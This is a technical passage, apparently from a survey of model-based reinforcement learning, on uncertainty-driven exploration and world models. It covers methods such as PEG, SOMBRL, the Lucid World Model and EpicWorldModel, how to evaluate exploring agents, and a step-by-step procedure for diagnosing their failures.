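Plan2Explore uses one policy both to reach the edge of the region it has already explored and to explore there. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) splits these tasks between two policies. Its agent, LEXA, trains an "explorer" on ensemble disagreement and an "achiever" to reach any goal given as an image. Both train in the same world model. The achiever's reward can come from a network trained on the achiever's own imagined rollouts to predict the number of steps between two latent states.

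LEXA draws its goals at random from the replay buffer, so many of them lie in the middle of familiar territory. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) replaces the random draw with a search for goals from which exploration should be productive. The method, PEG, first sends the achiever towards a goal and then lets the explorer take over. It scores a goal $g$ by

$$P^E(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^E(s_T)\big]$$

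where $s_T$ is the state in which the achiever ends up when it aims for $g$, and $V^E$ is the explorer's value function. As *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (2024) explains, PEG estimates the score by imagining several attempts at the goal and averaging the values of their final states.

Suppose the agent in the building considers three goals. In four imagined attempts at the locked door, the achiever ends in states worth 9, 9, 3 and 3, so the goal scores their average, 6. A corner of the third room scores 5 in every attempt. The fourth room would be worth 20, but the achiever can't get in and always stops in a part of the corridor worth 2, so that goal scores 2. PEG picks the door because it scores each goal by where the agent is likely to end up, which can differ from the goal itself.

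### Optimistic planning for a task

An agent that already has a task can add a bonus for uncertainty to the task reward. The classical approach is to consider every transition model that fits the data and plan with the most favourable one. This takes a lot of computation because the planner has to choose the model as well as the actions. The usual shortcut is to let the planner shift each predicted state in a favourable direction, within the model's uncertainty. For a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 controls, the planner then has to choose 88 numbers per step instead of 21.

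Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, show that something much simpler also works. Their agent plans with its average model and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t, a_t)\|\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the model's epistemic uncertainty at each step. Suppose a familiar route has a predicted return of 4 and a total uncertainty of 0.05, and an untried route has a predicted return of 3 and a total uncertainty of 0.5. With $\lambda = 4$, the scores are 4.2 and 5, so the agent tries the new route. If the new route does return only 3 and its uncertainty falls to 0.1, its score drops to 3.4 and the agent goes back to the old one.

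The sum is optimistic because model errors can affect a plan's return only insofar as the plan passes through places where the model is wrong. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the uncertainty term is at least as large as the resulting error in return for every policy. Sukhija and colleagues prove that the regret after $N$ episodes then grows no faster than $\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma_N$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. For many smooth systems, $\Gamma_N$ grows slowly enough that the average regret per episode goes to zero.

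The proof assumes a Gaussian process model on fixed physical states, so it doesn't cover a learned encoder. In experiments, adding the method to Dreamer matched ordinary Dreamer on most image-based tasks and beat it on two, including the Atari game *Venture*, where ordinary Dreamer never scored. The difference was larger when Sukhija and colleagues penalized large movements. Ordinary Dreamer then failed two tasks that the optimistic version learned, because an agent that is penalized for moving and has not yet found the reward tends to keep still. The same thing happened with a real remote-controlled car that had to drift into a parking space. A greedy version succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay where it was, while the optimistic version learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes.

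Sukhija and coauthors developed two related methods. OpAx leaves out the task reward and plans only to learn the dynamics. MaxInfoRL adds an information reward to model-free agents and automatically adjusts that reward's weight. SOMBRL uses the same adjustment in its deep learning experiments.

### Uncertainty in a search tree

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible action sequences from the present state, extends one branch at a time, and averages the predicted returns back up to the root. The standard search treats all these predictions as equally reliable. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, attach a variance to every predicted reward and value, and pass it up the tree along with the return $\nu$:

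$$\text{Var}[\nu_k] = \text{Var}[r_k] + \gamma^2\, \text{Var}[\nu_{k+1}]$$

If the rewards are certain and the value of a state three steps below the root has variance 4, the variance at the root is $0.99^6 \times 4$, or about 3.8, and the standard deviation is about 1.9. The search adds a multiple of this standard deviation to the action's score, so uncertainty deep in the tree can influence the first move.

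On DeepSea, plain MuZero was practically unable to find the reward. A version that used uncertainty to choose actions but didn't pass it through the search tree solved the 40 × 40 grid in two of five runs and the 50 × 50 grid in none. With the full method, the agent needed far less experience.

Oren and colleagues also tested AlphaZero, which plans with the true rules, on writing short programs in a language with a single instruction. The agent measured novelty by counting visits to hashed states. It found a correct program much sooner when the hash covered only the program's example input and output than when it covered the whole state. Leaving the program text out of the hash steered the agent towards instructions that changed the output.

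The tree search is harder to combine with a learned state. Oren and colleagues list estimating uncertainty in an abstracted latent space like MuZero's as a separate difficulty. Their MuZero agent relied on a reliable novelty estimate and ignored uncertainty about the transitions. Novelty is also much easier to recognise in DeepSea than in a building seen through a camera.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

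Planning to explore assumes that an imagined route into unfamiliar states still looks unfamiliar when it reaches them. Berger and colleagues tested this assumption for the RSSM. They trained Dreamer agents on four control tasks (swinging up a pole, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move), with five runs per task. They did this for both the original RSSM and the later version, whose stochastic vector consists of discrete categories. They measured disagreement among an ensemble of five networks, each predicting the next latent state.

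After training, they imagined 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states in each run. They selected the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest from these rollouts, then ran ten new 50-step rollouts from each of these states.

To measure the true error, the researchers had to compare latent states with physical ones. They trained an additional decoder to convert latent states into body positions, and ran the imagined actions in the real simulator from the same starting state. The decoder barely changed the agents' performance, but its own inaccuracy adds to the measured error.

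Rollouts from familiar states became less accurate with every step, but their disagreement stayed low. Rollouts from unfamiliar states began with high disagreement, which soon dropped to the same level even though the predicted body positions were still wrong. The errors from unfamiliar starts shrank when the model received real images along the way.

A plot of the latent states suggests why. The rollouts from unfamiliar states drifted towards parts of the latent space that the training data covered well. The five networks' predictions agreed there because the networks had been trained on many similar latent states, and they could not detect that the rollout should never have reached that region. In the building example, the agent imagines entering an unknown room, but after a few steps the imagined room turns into the corridor.

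Berger and colleagues contrast this with an ensemble that predicts a cheetah's joint positions and speeds directly. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became visibly unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the error was easy to detect. This favours hand-crafted physical states, but the comparison is qualitative and relies on plots of selected rollouts. Berger and colleagues treat the drift as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The evidence that disagreement does not reliably track error is stronger, because they averaged 500 rollouts at each time step for each task and type of start.

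The imagined rewards were also too high. Berger and colleagues suggest that the trained agents performed well in the familiar regions, so a rollout that drifted into those regions also drifted towards reward.

### What the drift could do to an exploring agent

All of these agents learned from task reward, and Berger and colleagues did not test exploration, so the following point about Plan2Explore is an inference. If imagined rollouts return to familiar latent states, the planner will calculate less disagreement along a route than the agent would encounter in reality, and it may undervalue distant unknown regions.

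The effect could be large. Suppose every step in an unexplored wing of the building should earn an intrinsic reward of 0.5, compared with 0.1 in familiar places. Over 15 steps, the wing should earn an extra $15 \times 0.4 = 6$. If the rollout drifts back so quickly that the extra reward halves at each step, the predicted extra reward totals only about 0.8. The planner would then rank a nearby corner worth an extra 1 above the whole wing.

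The harm may be less in practice. An exploring agent collects more varied data, so its model is trained on a wider range of states. Its policy also learns to pick actions that keep disagreement high, which may counteract the drift. Disagreement remains informative close to a real observation, so the agent can still recognise an unfamiliar next step and explore outwards gradually. However, it would lose some of the long-range planning that distinguishes Plan2Explore from its one-step version.

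A designer can check for the problem by choosing stored sequences in which the agent reached somewhere new. The designer takes a copy of the networks from before that visit, uses it to imagine the same actions from the same starting point, and compares the predicted states with the real ones. If the imagined sequence ends somewhere familiar, its low disagreement is a poor guide to whether those actions lead somewhere new.

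### Shorter rollouts

The simplest response is to imagine fewer steps. Dreamer already uses about 15, far fewer than the 50 in Berger and colleagues' test. An agent can still learn about distant places from short rollouts because it starts them from stored states all over the building. If the agent once reached the far end of the corridor, 40 steps from its usual starting point, rollouts that begin there can detect the unknown wing. The value function then carries that information back to states nearer the starting point, one short rollout at a time.

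This works only if the agent has real experience near the edge of the unknown region. In Berger and colleagues' experiments, disagreement also fell early in the rollouts, so limiting rollouts to 15 steps probably reduces the problem without removing it.

### Carrying doubt along the rollout

A rollout that has passed through unfamiliar states should still be treated as uncertain, even if it later reaches familiar ones. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds this principle into its Lucid World Model, which requires discrete categorical latent states, as in recent versions of Dreamer.

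For each transition, the model estimates how much evidence $S$ it has. The doubt about the transition is

$$u = \frac{W}{W + S}$$

where $W$ is a constant, usually 2. In a simple table, $S$ would be the number of times the agent had taken that action in that state. After eight tries the doubt is 0.2, and before the first it is 1. A standard Dreamer model in effect assigns every transition the same doubt of 0.01, as if it had seen each one 198 times.

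A neural network has no such table, so the Lucid World Model takes the evidence from the outputs it already uses to predict the next state. An additional loss pushes the evidence towards zero, and only transitions in the training data raise it. Doubt can therefore be high for a new combination of a familiar state and action, such as choosing "open" at the door with the key for the first time.

The model converts doubt into trust and multiplies the trust along the rollout:

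$$C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1 - u_k}{1 - 0.01}$$

Suppose the doubt is 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 everywhere else. Trust starts at 1, falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, and then stays at 0.37 even if later steps look perfectly familiar. Wen and colleagues also considered passing doubt through the latent state, but found that the doubt from a step would be lost almost immediately. When training the policy, they give less weight to imagined rewards after a doubtful step and rely more on the value function.

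The Lucid World Model was tested on four types of world model and compared with 17 other measures of uncertainty. One test opened a room that had been sealed during training and measured how well each signal separated images of this room from familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Dreamer, the Lucid World Model scored 0.77, while disagreement among five transition predictors scored 0.33. Disagreement therefore tended to be lower for the new room than for familiar ones, presumably because its walls looked like all the others. With another type of world model, disagreement scored 0.83 and the Lucid World Model scored 0.96. Ensemble disagreement can therefore detect a new place with some world models, but a designer shouldn't assume that it will be high there.

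In a second test, the models simulated 40 random actions from each of 48 known states. The Lucid World Model's uncertainty usually rose above its normal range within ten steps, as the rollouts moved away from familiar states. The same measure in an unmodified Dreamer model didn't respond.

Carrying trust forward also helped identify bad predictions. When Wen and colleagues discarded the least trusted fifth of imagined steps in one task, the average error of the rest fell by 32%, compared with 19% when they used each step's own uncertainty. Much of this improvement came from discarding later steps, which are usually worse. Across three tasks, discarding the last steps worked about as well as using trust, which supports the case for short rollouts. Among steps at the same depth, discarding the least trusted ones still reduced the error by up to 23%.

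So far, the Lucid World Model uses doubt to make an agent cautious. In a maze demonstration with a single pair of runs, the agent reached the goal in 190 steps when it turned back after its doubt stayed high, compared with 362 when it ignored its doubt. An exploring agent would need to do the opposite and seek places where its doubt is high, while trusting the route there.

Using doubt as an intrinsic reward would also bring back the noisy television problem. Wen and colleagues' analysis of a single transition shows that if all categories of the next state are equally likely, the additional loss removes all the evidence, so doubt stays at 1 however often the agent has seen the transition. A screen of random pictures could come close to this case. Persistent doubt matters less when it serves as a warning, because randomness also makes a prediction unreliable.

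### Imagining several futures

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of uncertainty. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to go to a fridge it cannot see. A model that predicts a single future will put the fridge where it usually was in the training data, and the robot may drive the wrong way.

EpicWorldModel predicts several possible futures. It starts from different samples of random noise and turns each into a future latent state consistent with the robot's recent observations and planned actions. The variance $U$ among these samples becomes a bonus in the planner, which looks for the action sequence with the lowest

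$$\text{average distance to the goal} - \beta\, U$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of exploration. If turning left could reveal either a fridge or a blank wall, the samples differ and the bonus is high. Once the robot has looked, they agree and the bonus disappears.

In a large maze with a limited field of view, EpicWorldModel reached the goal in 86% of trials, compared with 64.5% for LeWorldModel, a similar model that predicts only one future. The paper's claimed improvement of "up to 22%" refers to this difference in percentage points. In a separate test, the success rate was 85.5% with the bonus and 79.5% without it ($\beta = 0$), so predicting several futures seems to have helped more than seeking out uncertain ones. Sampling also takes more computation, but giving LeWorldModel up to 20 times as many candidate plans raised its success rate only to 74%.

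The bonus was most useful when the goal was hidden. In a simulated kitchen, it raised successes from 1 to 5 in the six trials where less than half of the goal was visible at the start. In the 22 trials where the goal was almost fully visible, successes fell from 21 to 19. There were few trials, but the results fit the idea that an agent should stop exploring once it can see what it is looking for.

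The variance in EpicWorldModel differs from ensemble disagreement. If the key in the building were in a random room in each episode, five models would, after enough training, all predict the same probability for each room. Their disagreement would be zero, so an agent rewarded for disagreement would have no reason to look for the key. The samples from a single EpicWorldModel would still differ, because the key could be in any room, so its planner would send the agent to look for it.

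But the samples also differ when the agent looks at the random screen, and further looking never reduces their variance. Feng and colleagues justify the bonus as expected information gain, but the information is about which noise sample produced the future, not about the rules of the environment, so every coin toss counts as informative. They report no test with a random distraction.

The variance can also miss gaps in the training data, because a single model may produce nearly identical samples for a place those data don't cover. The agent does not learn from what it finds in these experiments. Feng and colleagues trained the model on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, so the agent explores to find a goal in the current episode rather than to improve its world model.

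A designer who needs both kinds of exploration could train several such models. Differences between their average predictions would indicate missing data, while the spread within each model's predictions would indicate how many futures are possible. To avoid the screen, the agent would also have to predict whether looking will reduce that spread.

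## Testing an exploring agent and diagnosing its failures

An agent's intrinsic reward is a poor test of how well it has explored. The reward can fall to zero because the encoder has collapsed, and an imagined rollout can contain familiar states where the real environment has unfamiliar ones. Designers therefore measure how many hand-crafted states the agent has visited, how well it does a task with little or no further practice, and how accurately its world model predicts data it has not trained on.

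### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a given set of states that the agent has visited. A designer chooses this set by hand, usually as positions on a grid, even when the agent learns its own states from images.

This choice can decide which agent looks better. Suppose the corridor and the first three rooms of the building have 75 of its 100 tiles. Agent A visits all 75 and never picks up the key. Agent B visits 30 tiles, picks up the key, and then visits 60 tiles while holding it, 20 of which it had seen before. If the designer counts positions alone, A covers 75% of the tiles and B covers 70%. If the designer counts each tile separately with and without the key, there are 175 reachable combinations (75 without the key and 100 with it), and B covers 51% of them to A's 43%.

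Some designers restrict the count to what later tasks need. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) counts a four-legged robot's positions only within the square its later tasks can use. This suits those tasks, but the robot gets no credit for exploring outside the square.

An agent may also do well on a measure because it trained on it. *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (2020) compared agents rewarded for the area, objects or landmarks they had visited. In one of two collections of indoor scenes, each agent generally did better than most others on the measure it was rewarded for. In the other collection, the agents rewarded for area did best on most measures.

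Coverage also ignores how often the agent visits each state. An agent that spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of three others has covered every room, but the normalised entropy of its visits is only 0.12, compared with 1 for evenly spread visits. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) computes this entropy from a simulator's true states and measures how well policies trained on the data perform. The exploration strategy with the highest entropy also produced the best policies, which is some evidence that the measure is useful.

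Finally, a designer has to decide whether to count everything the agent visited during training or only what its final policy visits. *METRA* (2023) reports both. In its kitchen environment, most methods reached the maximum on the training count, so that count could not distinguish between them.

Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, tested several agents with intrinsic rewards in a simple grid world. The agents visited different regions over the course of training, but their policies at any one time often concentrated on a single region, so the replay buffer was diverse even though the final behaviour was not. This matters a lot if only the policy carries over to a later task, but it may not matter if that task can use the buffer.

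### Scores on later tasks

To test whether the agent's experience is useful, the designer can supply a reward function, let the agent train a policy in imagined rollouts, and score that policy on the task without further practice in the environment. Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore this way.

The test needs stored experience that contains the reward. Pratticò and colleagues object that in many sparse-reward tasks, an agent discovers what counts as success only by succeeding. In the building, an agent that has never entered the fourth room has no rewarded step in its buffer, so its reward predictor learns to output zero everywhere. The agent would probably fail the task whether it had learned all about the key or had never seen it.

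A little practice can distinguish these two agents, because the one that already carries the key around should open the door sooner. But the score after practice may depend on any world model, stored data or policy the agent already had. A designer can find out which one helped by resetting the others. The score also depends on the amount of practice, so *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) tests the same pretrained policy separately on exploration, on adapting with limited experience, and as a starting point for longer training.

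### Prediction error on held-out data

The error of a world model depends heavily on who collected the test data. If an agent has only been in one corridor, its model will predict new images of that corridor very well. The test images should therefore come from all over the environment, which usually means the designer has to collect them.

Averaging over pixels also hides errors on small objects. Suppose each pixel of the random screen is 0 or 1 and the screen fills half the image. The best prediction, 0.5, leaves an average squared error of 0.125 over the whole image. Missing the key, with an error of 1 on each of its 20 pixels, adds about 0.005. Errors in latent space avoid this problem but aren't comparable between encoders, because they depend on the scale of the latent vectors.

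In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that neither next-frame prediction nor task reward tests whether an agent understands an environment as a whole. Prediction accuracy is measured only on the kind of experience in the test data, and a high reward may come from a memorised policy. In their protocol, the agent first explores without reward and can reset the environment at any time. It then attempts a scored task in an altered version of the environment.

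The benchmark has 43 grid worlds with three tasks each. The agent fills in hidden parts of a final image, reports when the rules of the environment have changed, or plans a route to a target arrangement. In the building, the rule-change task might involve a door that no longer needs the key, which an agent could notice only if it had learned the old rule.

The scores depend only on behaviour, so the protocol can compare a learned latent state with a hand-crafted one, or an agent with a person. The 517 human participants did much better than the five frontier models in the study. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in both exploration and belief updating, and a low score alone doesn't show which of the two went wrong.

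### A warning from Atari

For several years, researchers tuned their intrinsic rewards on *Montezuma's Revenge* and presented high scores there as progress in exploration. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether the gains carried over to other games. They combined one learning algorithm, Rainbow, with RND, ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count. The baseline was $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

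After 200 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND did no better than the two older pseudo-counts, but all three averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than the baseline. On six other games with sparse rewards, the intrinsic rewards made no visible difference overall. On *Gravitar*, the baseline scored clearly higher, averaging 1,148 points after 50 million frames, compared with 991 for RND and 636 for one of the pseudo-counts.

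Across all 60 games, the intrinsic rewards raised some scores and lowered others by roughly as much. Methods that did better on *Montezuma's Revenge* tended to do worse on the rest. Ali Taïga and colleagues then tuned two of the methods on five different games, which did not change the conclusion. Training for a billion frames did not change it either, since most scores on the hard games levelled off or fell.

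The learning algorithm may explain part of this. Researchers had classified the six games as hard because an older agent, DQN, did poorly on them with random exploration. Rainbow replays informative transitions more often, so it may learn from a rare event without needing an intrinsic reward to make it return there. A designer who changes the learning algorithm and the intrinsic reward at the same time can easily attribute an improvement to the wrong one.

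Intrinsic rewards can help on more than one game. BYOL-Explore later did well on most of ten hard Atari games. But a test should include tasks that need little exploration as well as tasks that need a lot. In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) judge their method by its average performance across Atari games and simulated control tasks. The method rewards an agent for pursuing random goals in a latent space, and on average it beat both random action noise and novelty rewards.

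### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Keller and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of intrinsic rewards for world models, testing 24 rewards in the same Dreamer agent. Nine of the rewards are for prediction errors, uncertainty or learning progress, and four are for reaching rarely visited states. The other eleven are for competence, meaning that the agent can reliably produce distinguishable outcomes, such as a set of skills that an observer could tell apart.

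They trained the latent state in three ways. Standard Dreamer reconstructs the current image, NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's next output, and R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the encoder's current output. They blocked all reward gradients during exploration, so a reward could change the world model only by changing the data it was trained on.

The agents explored three kinds of environment:

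- simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, for 1 million steps;
- a kitchen with a robot arm, also for 1 million steps;
- *Craftax*, the survival game, for 5 million steps.

In the first test, the agents performed tasks without any practice. On 25 control tasks with body sensors as input, agents using several of the rewards matched an agent trained on each task. On *Craftax*, where the agents saw only images, the best result was 51% of the trained agent's score. Many of the rewards for rare states and competence beat random exploration on the control tasks but gave no benefit on *Craftax*.

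In the kitchen tests, the RND agent opened the microwave every time, no agent opened the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL ever operated the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. Keller and colleagues used different versions of their code for different groups of methods in these tests, so they don't treat the results as a precise ranking.

In the second test, new task networks first trained for 5,000 updates inside the frozen world model, and then the whole agent practised the task. Never Give Up, with image reconstruction, scored 15.8 on *Craftax* in this test, compared with 5.9 when training from scratch.

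Its 500,000 steps of practice matched about 3.1 million steps of ordinary training, a saving of 2.6 million. Two such tasks in the same game would therefore make up for the 5 million steps of exploration. The 3.1 million is approximate because the score of 15.8 comes from an agent that always took its preferred action, while the learning curve used for comparison comes from one that sampled its actions.

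### No reward wins everywhere

Keller and colleagues compared simple rewards with more elaborate related ones by averaging the gain from exploration over nine settings. Each setting pairs one of the three ways of training the latent state with *Craftax*, a walker using body sensors, or a walker using images. The walker explored in a standing task and then learned to run. The gain is the improvement over starting from scratch, as a percentage of the score of an agent fully trained on the task.

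| Simpler reward | Mean gain | Related rewards | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the model's own latent state | 17.7% | ICM, with separate features | 12.8% |
| | | C-TeC, with separate temporal features | 0.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% | MAX, which compares whole distributions | 18.0% |
| | | CIG, with a correction for repetition | 10.7% |
| RND | 20.1% | Never Give Up | 23.8% |
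| APT-style variant | −1.7% | Proto-RL | 25.8% |

An extra set of features did not help prediction error on average, perhaps because the world model's latent state already contained the information needed for the reward. But the additions in Never Give Up and Proto-RL did help.

The largest difference is between the APT-style variant and Proto-RL, but the variant's poor result of −1.7% is only weak evidence about the original APT. The original trains its encoder with a contrastive loss, while the variant trains its features to increase the distance between neighbours, which is also what it rewards. The variant can therefore make states look more novel by moving their features apart, a problem that *RIDE* avoids with a separate encoder.

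Proto-RL had the highest average of these ten rewards, but Never Give Up scored highest on *Craftax*. The best world model to pair with a reward also depended on the input. When the walker used body sensors, RND with R2-Dreamer gave the highest score after practice, while ICM with R2-Dreamer reduced the practice needed the most. When it used images, image reconstruction worked particularly well with rewards for prediction error and for rare states in the tests without practice. On *Craftax*, the competence rewards did better without reconstruction, unlike the other two groups.

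A designer who picks the best reward and the best representation separately therefore may not get the best pair. The comparison also doesn't show what makes a good pair, because the three versions of Dreamer differ in their additional networks and loss weights as well as in what they predict.

### More imagination, worse adaptation

Keller and colleagues also varied how long the task policy trained in imagination before it practised in the real environment. They compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates for seven of the best rewards. For the walker with images, more updates improved the score both before and after practice.

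On *Craftax*, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the first score but reduced the benefit after practice. With 500,000 updates, the first score stopped improving and adaptation became much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicts familiar situations well but poorly represents the steps needed for further progress. The policy then settles on what works in the model and is slow to try anything else.

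This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that imagined rollouts drift back to familiar states, although neither study tested the connection. The policy with 500,000 updates had also trained during exploration, while the world model was still changing, so its trouble may come partly from behavior it learned in earlier versions of the latent space. The policies with 5,000 and 50,000 updates both trained in a frozen world model, so the difference between them is cleaner evidence.

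The study cannot isolate the effect of representation drift, because even the fixed random networks of RND and RE3 took the world model's changing memory vector as input. A direct test would compute the same reward from two copies of one encoder, one frozen and one changing.

### A diagnostic procedure

Suppose an agent visits every open room but never does anything with the key. The encoder may omit the key, the reward may have drifted, the agent may have spent its time watching the random screen, or the policy may have failed to learn from a good reward. The steps below help separate these causes. The first two need only saved networks and data, so they should come before the reruns, which take more compute.

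| Step | New training run? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encode a fixed set of observations | no | Castanet and colleagues measured movement this way. Comparing distances follows from how drift works. |
| Compare stored rewards with recomputed ones | no | Follows from how drift works. Recurrent agents have a similar problem with stored memory states. |
| Use a frozen random encoder for the reward | yes | Published practice |
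| Use true states | yes | Published practice. Changing the reward and the policy separately follows from how the agent works. |
| Add a source of noise | yes | Published practice. Repeating the test with a frozen encoder follows from how the agent works. |

### Checks on saved data

In the first check, the designer encodes perhaps a few hundred observations from across the environment with each saved version of the encoder. Castanet and colleagues reported the average distance that the latent states moved between versions. This distance gives a quick warning, but it also responds to changes that don't matter.

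Suppose the hall has the latent state (1, 0) with or without the key, and the third room has (0, 1). The encoder then rotates the latent space by 90 degrees and doubles its scale. Both latent states move by about 2.2, although the encoder has learned nothing about the key. The distances between states are more informative. The distance from the hall to the third room doubles from 1.4 to 2.8, while the distance between the hall with the key and the hall without it stays at 0. If that distance becomes positive, the encoder has started to represent the key.

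The set should therefore include pairs that differ in one important respect. If the camera doesn't show the difference, each example has to be a whole sequence, such as one in which the agent picks up the key and walks to the hall. The current network should process the sequence from the start of the episode. If the stored part begins later, the designer can use "burn-in", in which the network first runs through some earlier steps to build up its memory, without learning from them. *Acme* (2020), a software framework for reinforcement learning, describes this method for training recurrent agents.

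If the encoder never separates the two halls, the reward can't differ between them, and the designer should change the encoder's loss or its data. If the encoder does represent the key but the policy becomes unstable whenever the latent states move, the policy may need a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. In the mazes of Castanet and colleagues, a copy that moved 5% of the way towards the current encoder at each update gave a good balance, while one that moved only 1% was too slow.

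The second check compares the reward the agent received for a transition with the reward it would receive now. The difference combines encoder drift with the expected loss of novelty from later visits, but the designer can separate the two if the reward is based on a memory of past states. Suppose the agent earned 0.40 for entering a room. With the old encoder and a memory updated with all later visits, the reward is 0.15. With the current encoder and the same memory re-encoded, it is 0.30. The later visits therefore lowered the reward by 0.25, and the change of encoder raised it by 0.15.

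Prediction error and ensemble disagreement need more work. Forward models trained on the new latent states don't work with the old encoder, so the designer has to train new ones on the old latent states, using all the data collected since. It may be easier to recompute rewards for transitions that the agent hasn't come near since it stored them. Their novelty should have changed little, so a large change in reward suggests drift, forgetting or further training on old data.

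### Reruns with other states

Computing the reward from a frozen random encoder removes drift from the reward. This encoder should take images as input, and the policy and world model should keep their own learned encoder. Otherwise the result is as hard to interpret as that of BYOL-Explore's run with fixed targets, where fixing the targets may also have worsened the representation the policy used.

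If exploration becomes steadier and more effective with fixed random features, drift in the learned representation is a likely cause of the earlier problems. But random features also contain different information from learned ones, which could also explain the improvement, so the designer should add a run that computes the reward from a frozen copy of the agent's trained encoder. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* made nearly the same comparison for language models, and freezing the network improved the result.

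Replacing the learned states with true ones shows how much of an agent's failure comes from the representation. Pratticò and colleagues trained several agents in a U-shaped maze, once from images and once from the position and speed of a ball. The table gives the average share of grid cells that each final policy visited over 50 attempts. Their own method, ROVER, trains a policy to spread its visits evenly over the latent space. CIC, one of the competence rewards, learns a set of distinct skills.

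| Method | From images | From true states |
|---|---|---|
| ROVER | 81% | 83% |
| Random actions | 76% | 76% |
| APT with ICM features | 65% | 65% |
| RND | 24% | 48% |
| CIC | 20% | 82% |
| MAXENT, which seeks evenly spread visits | 17% | 20% |

CIC's failure with images seems to come mostly from the representation, since CIC nearly matched ROVER when it had the true states. MAXENT did badly with both images and true states, so a better encoder would probably not fix it. RND falls between CIC and MAXENT. Random actions beat most of the trained policies, so a test should always include them as a baseline.

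These differences are averages over nine training runs, and some are uncertain. APT's results from images varied by 28 percentage points from run to run, so its average could easily be off by 9 points, and it may not be worse than random actions. ROVER also had an advantage in the second column, because its version with true states spread its visits over positions alone, which is what the test counted.

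In the building, the designer can first give the true state, including whether the agent holds the key, only to the intrinsic reward. If the agent then starts using the key, the reward's encoder was at fault. If it doesn't, the designer can give the true state to the policy as well, because without information about the key, the policy may be unable to follow even a good reward. If the agent still fails, the problem is probably in the reward formula, the planning or the learning algorithm.

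### Adding noise on purpose

The last step is to add a source of randomness and see whether the agent gets stuck watching it. Burda and colleagues used a television whose channel the agent could change. Bhaskara and Wang made half of a grid random and measured how well the world model learned the other half. This is a better measure than time spent away from the noise, because an agent can avoid the noise and still learn nothing.

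They kept the representation simple so that differences in the results would come from the reward. An agent with a camera needs a harder test, in which the noise appears in the images and the encoder has to deal with it. The test should include one screen that changes by itself and one that changes when the agent acts, since inverse dynamics features can ignore only the first.

A screen showing random pictures can attract the agent through the reward, or it can fill the encoder with those pictures and leave it less capacity to represent the key. To tell these problems apart, the designer can train the encoder with the screen off, freeze it, and then switch the screen on. If the agent still stays in front of the screen, the reward needs a correction for noise. If the agent explores normally with the frozen encoder but not with one that keeps training, the pictures are probably changing the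 representation, and it is better to try a different encoder loss first.
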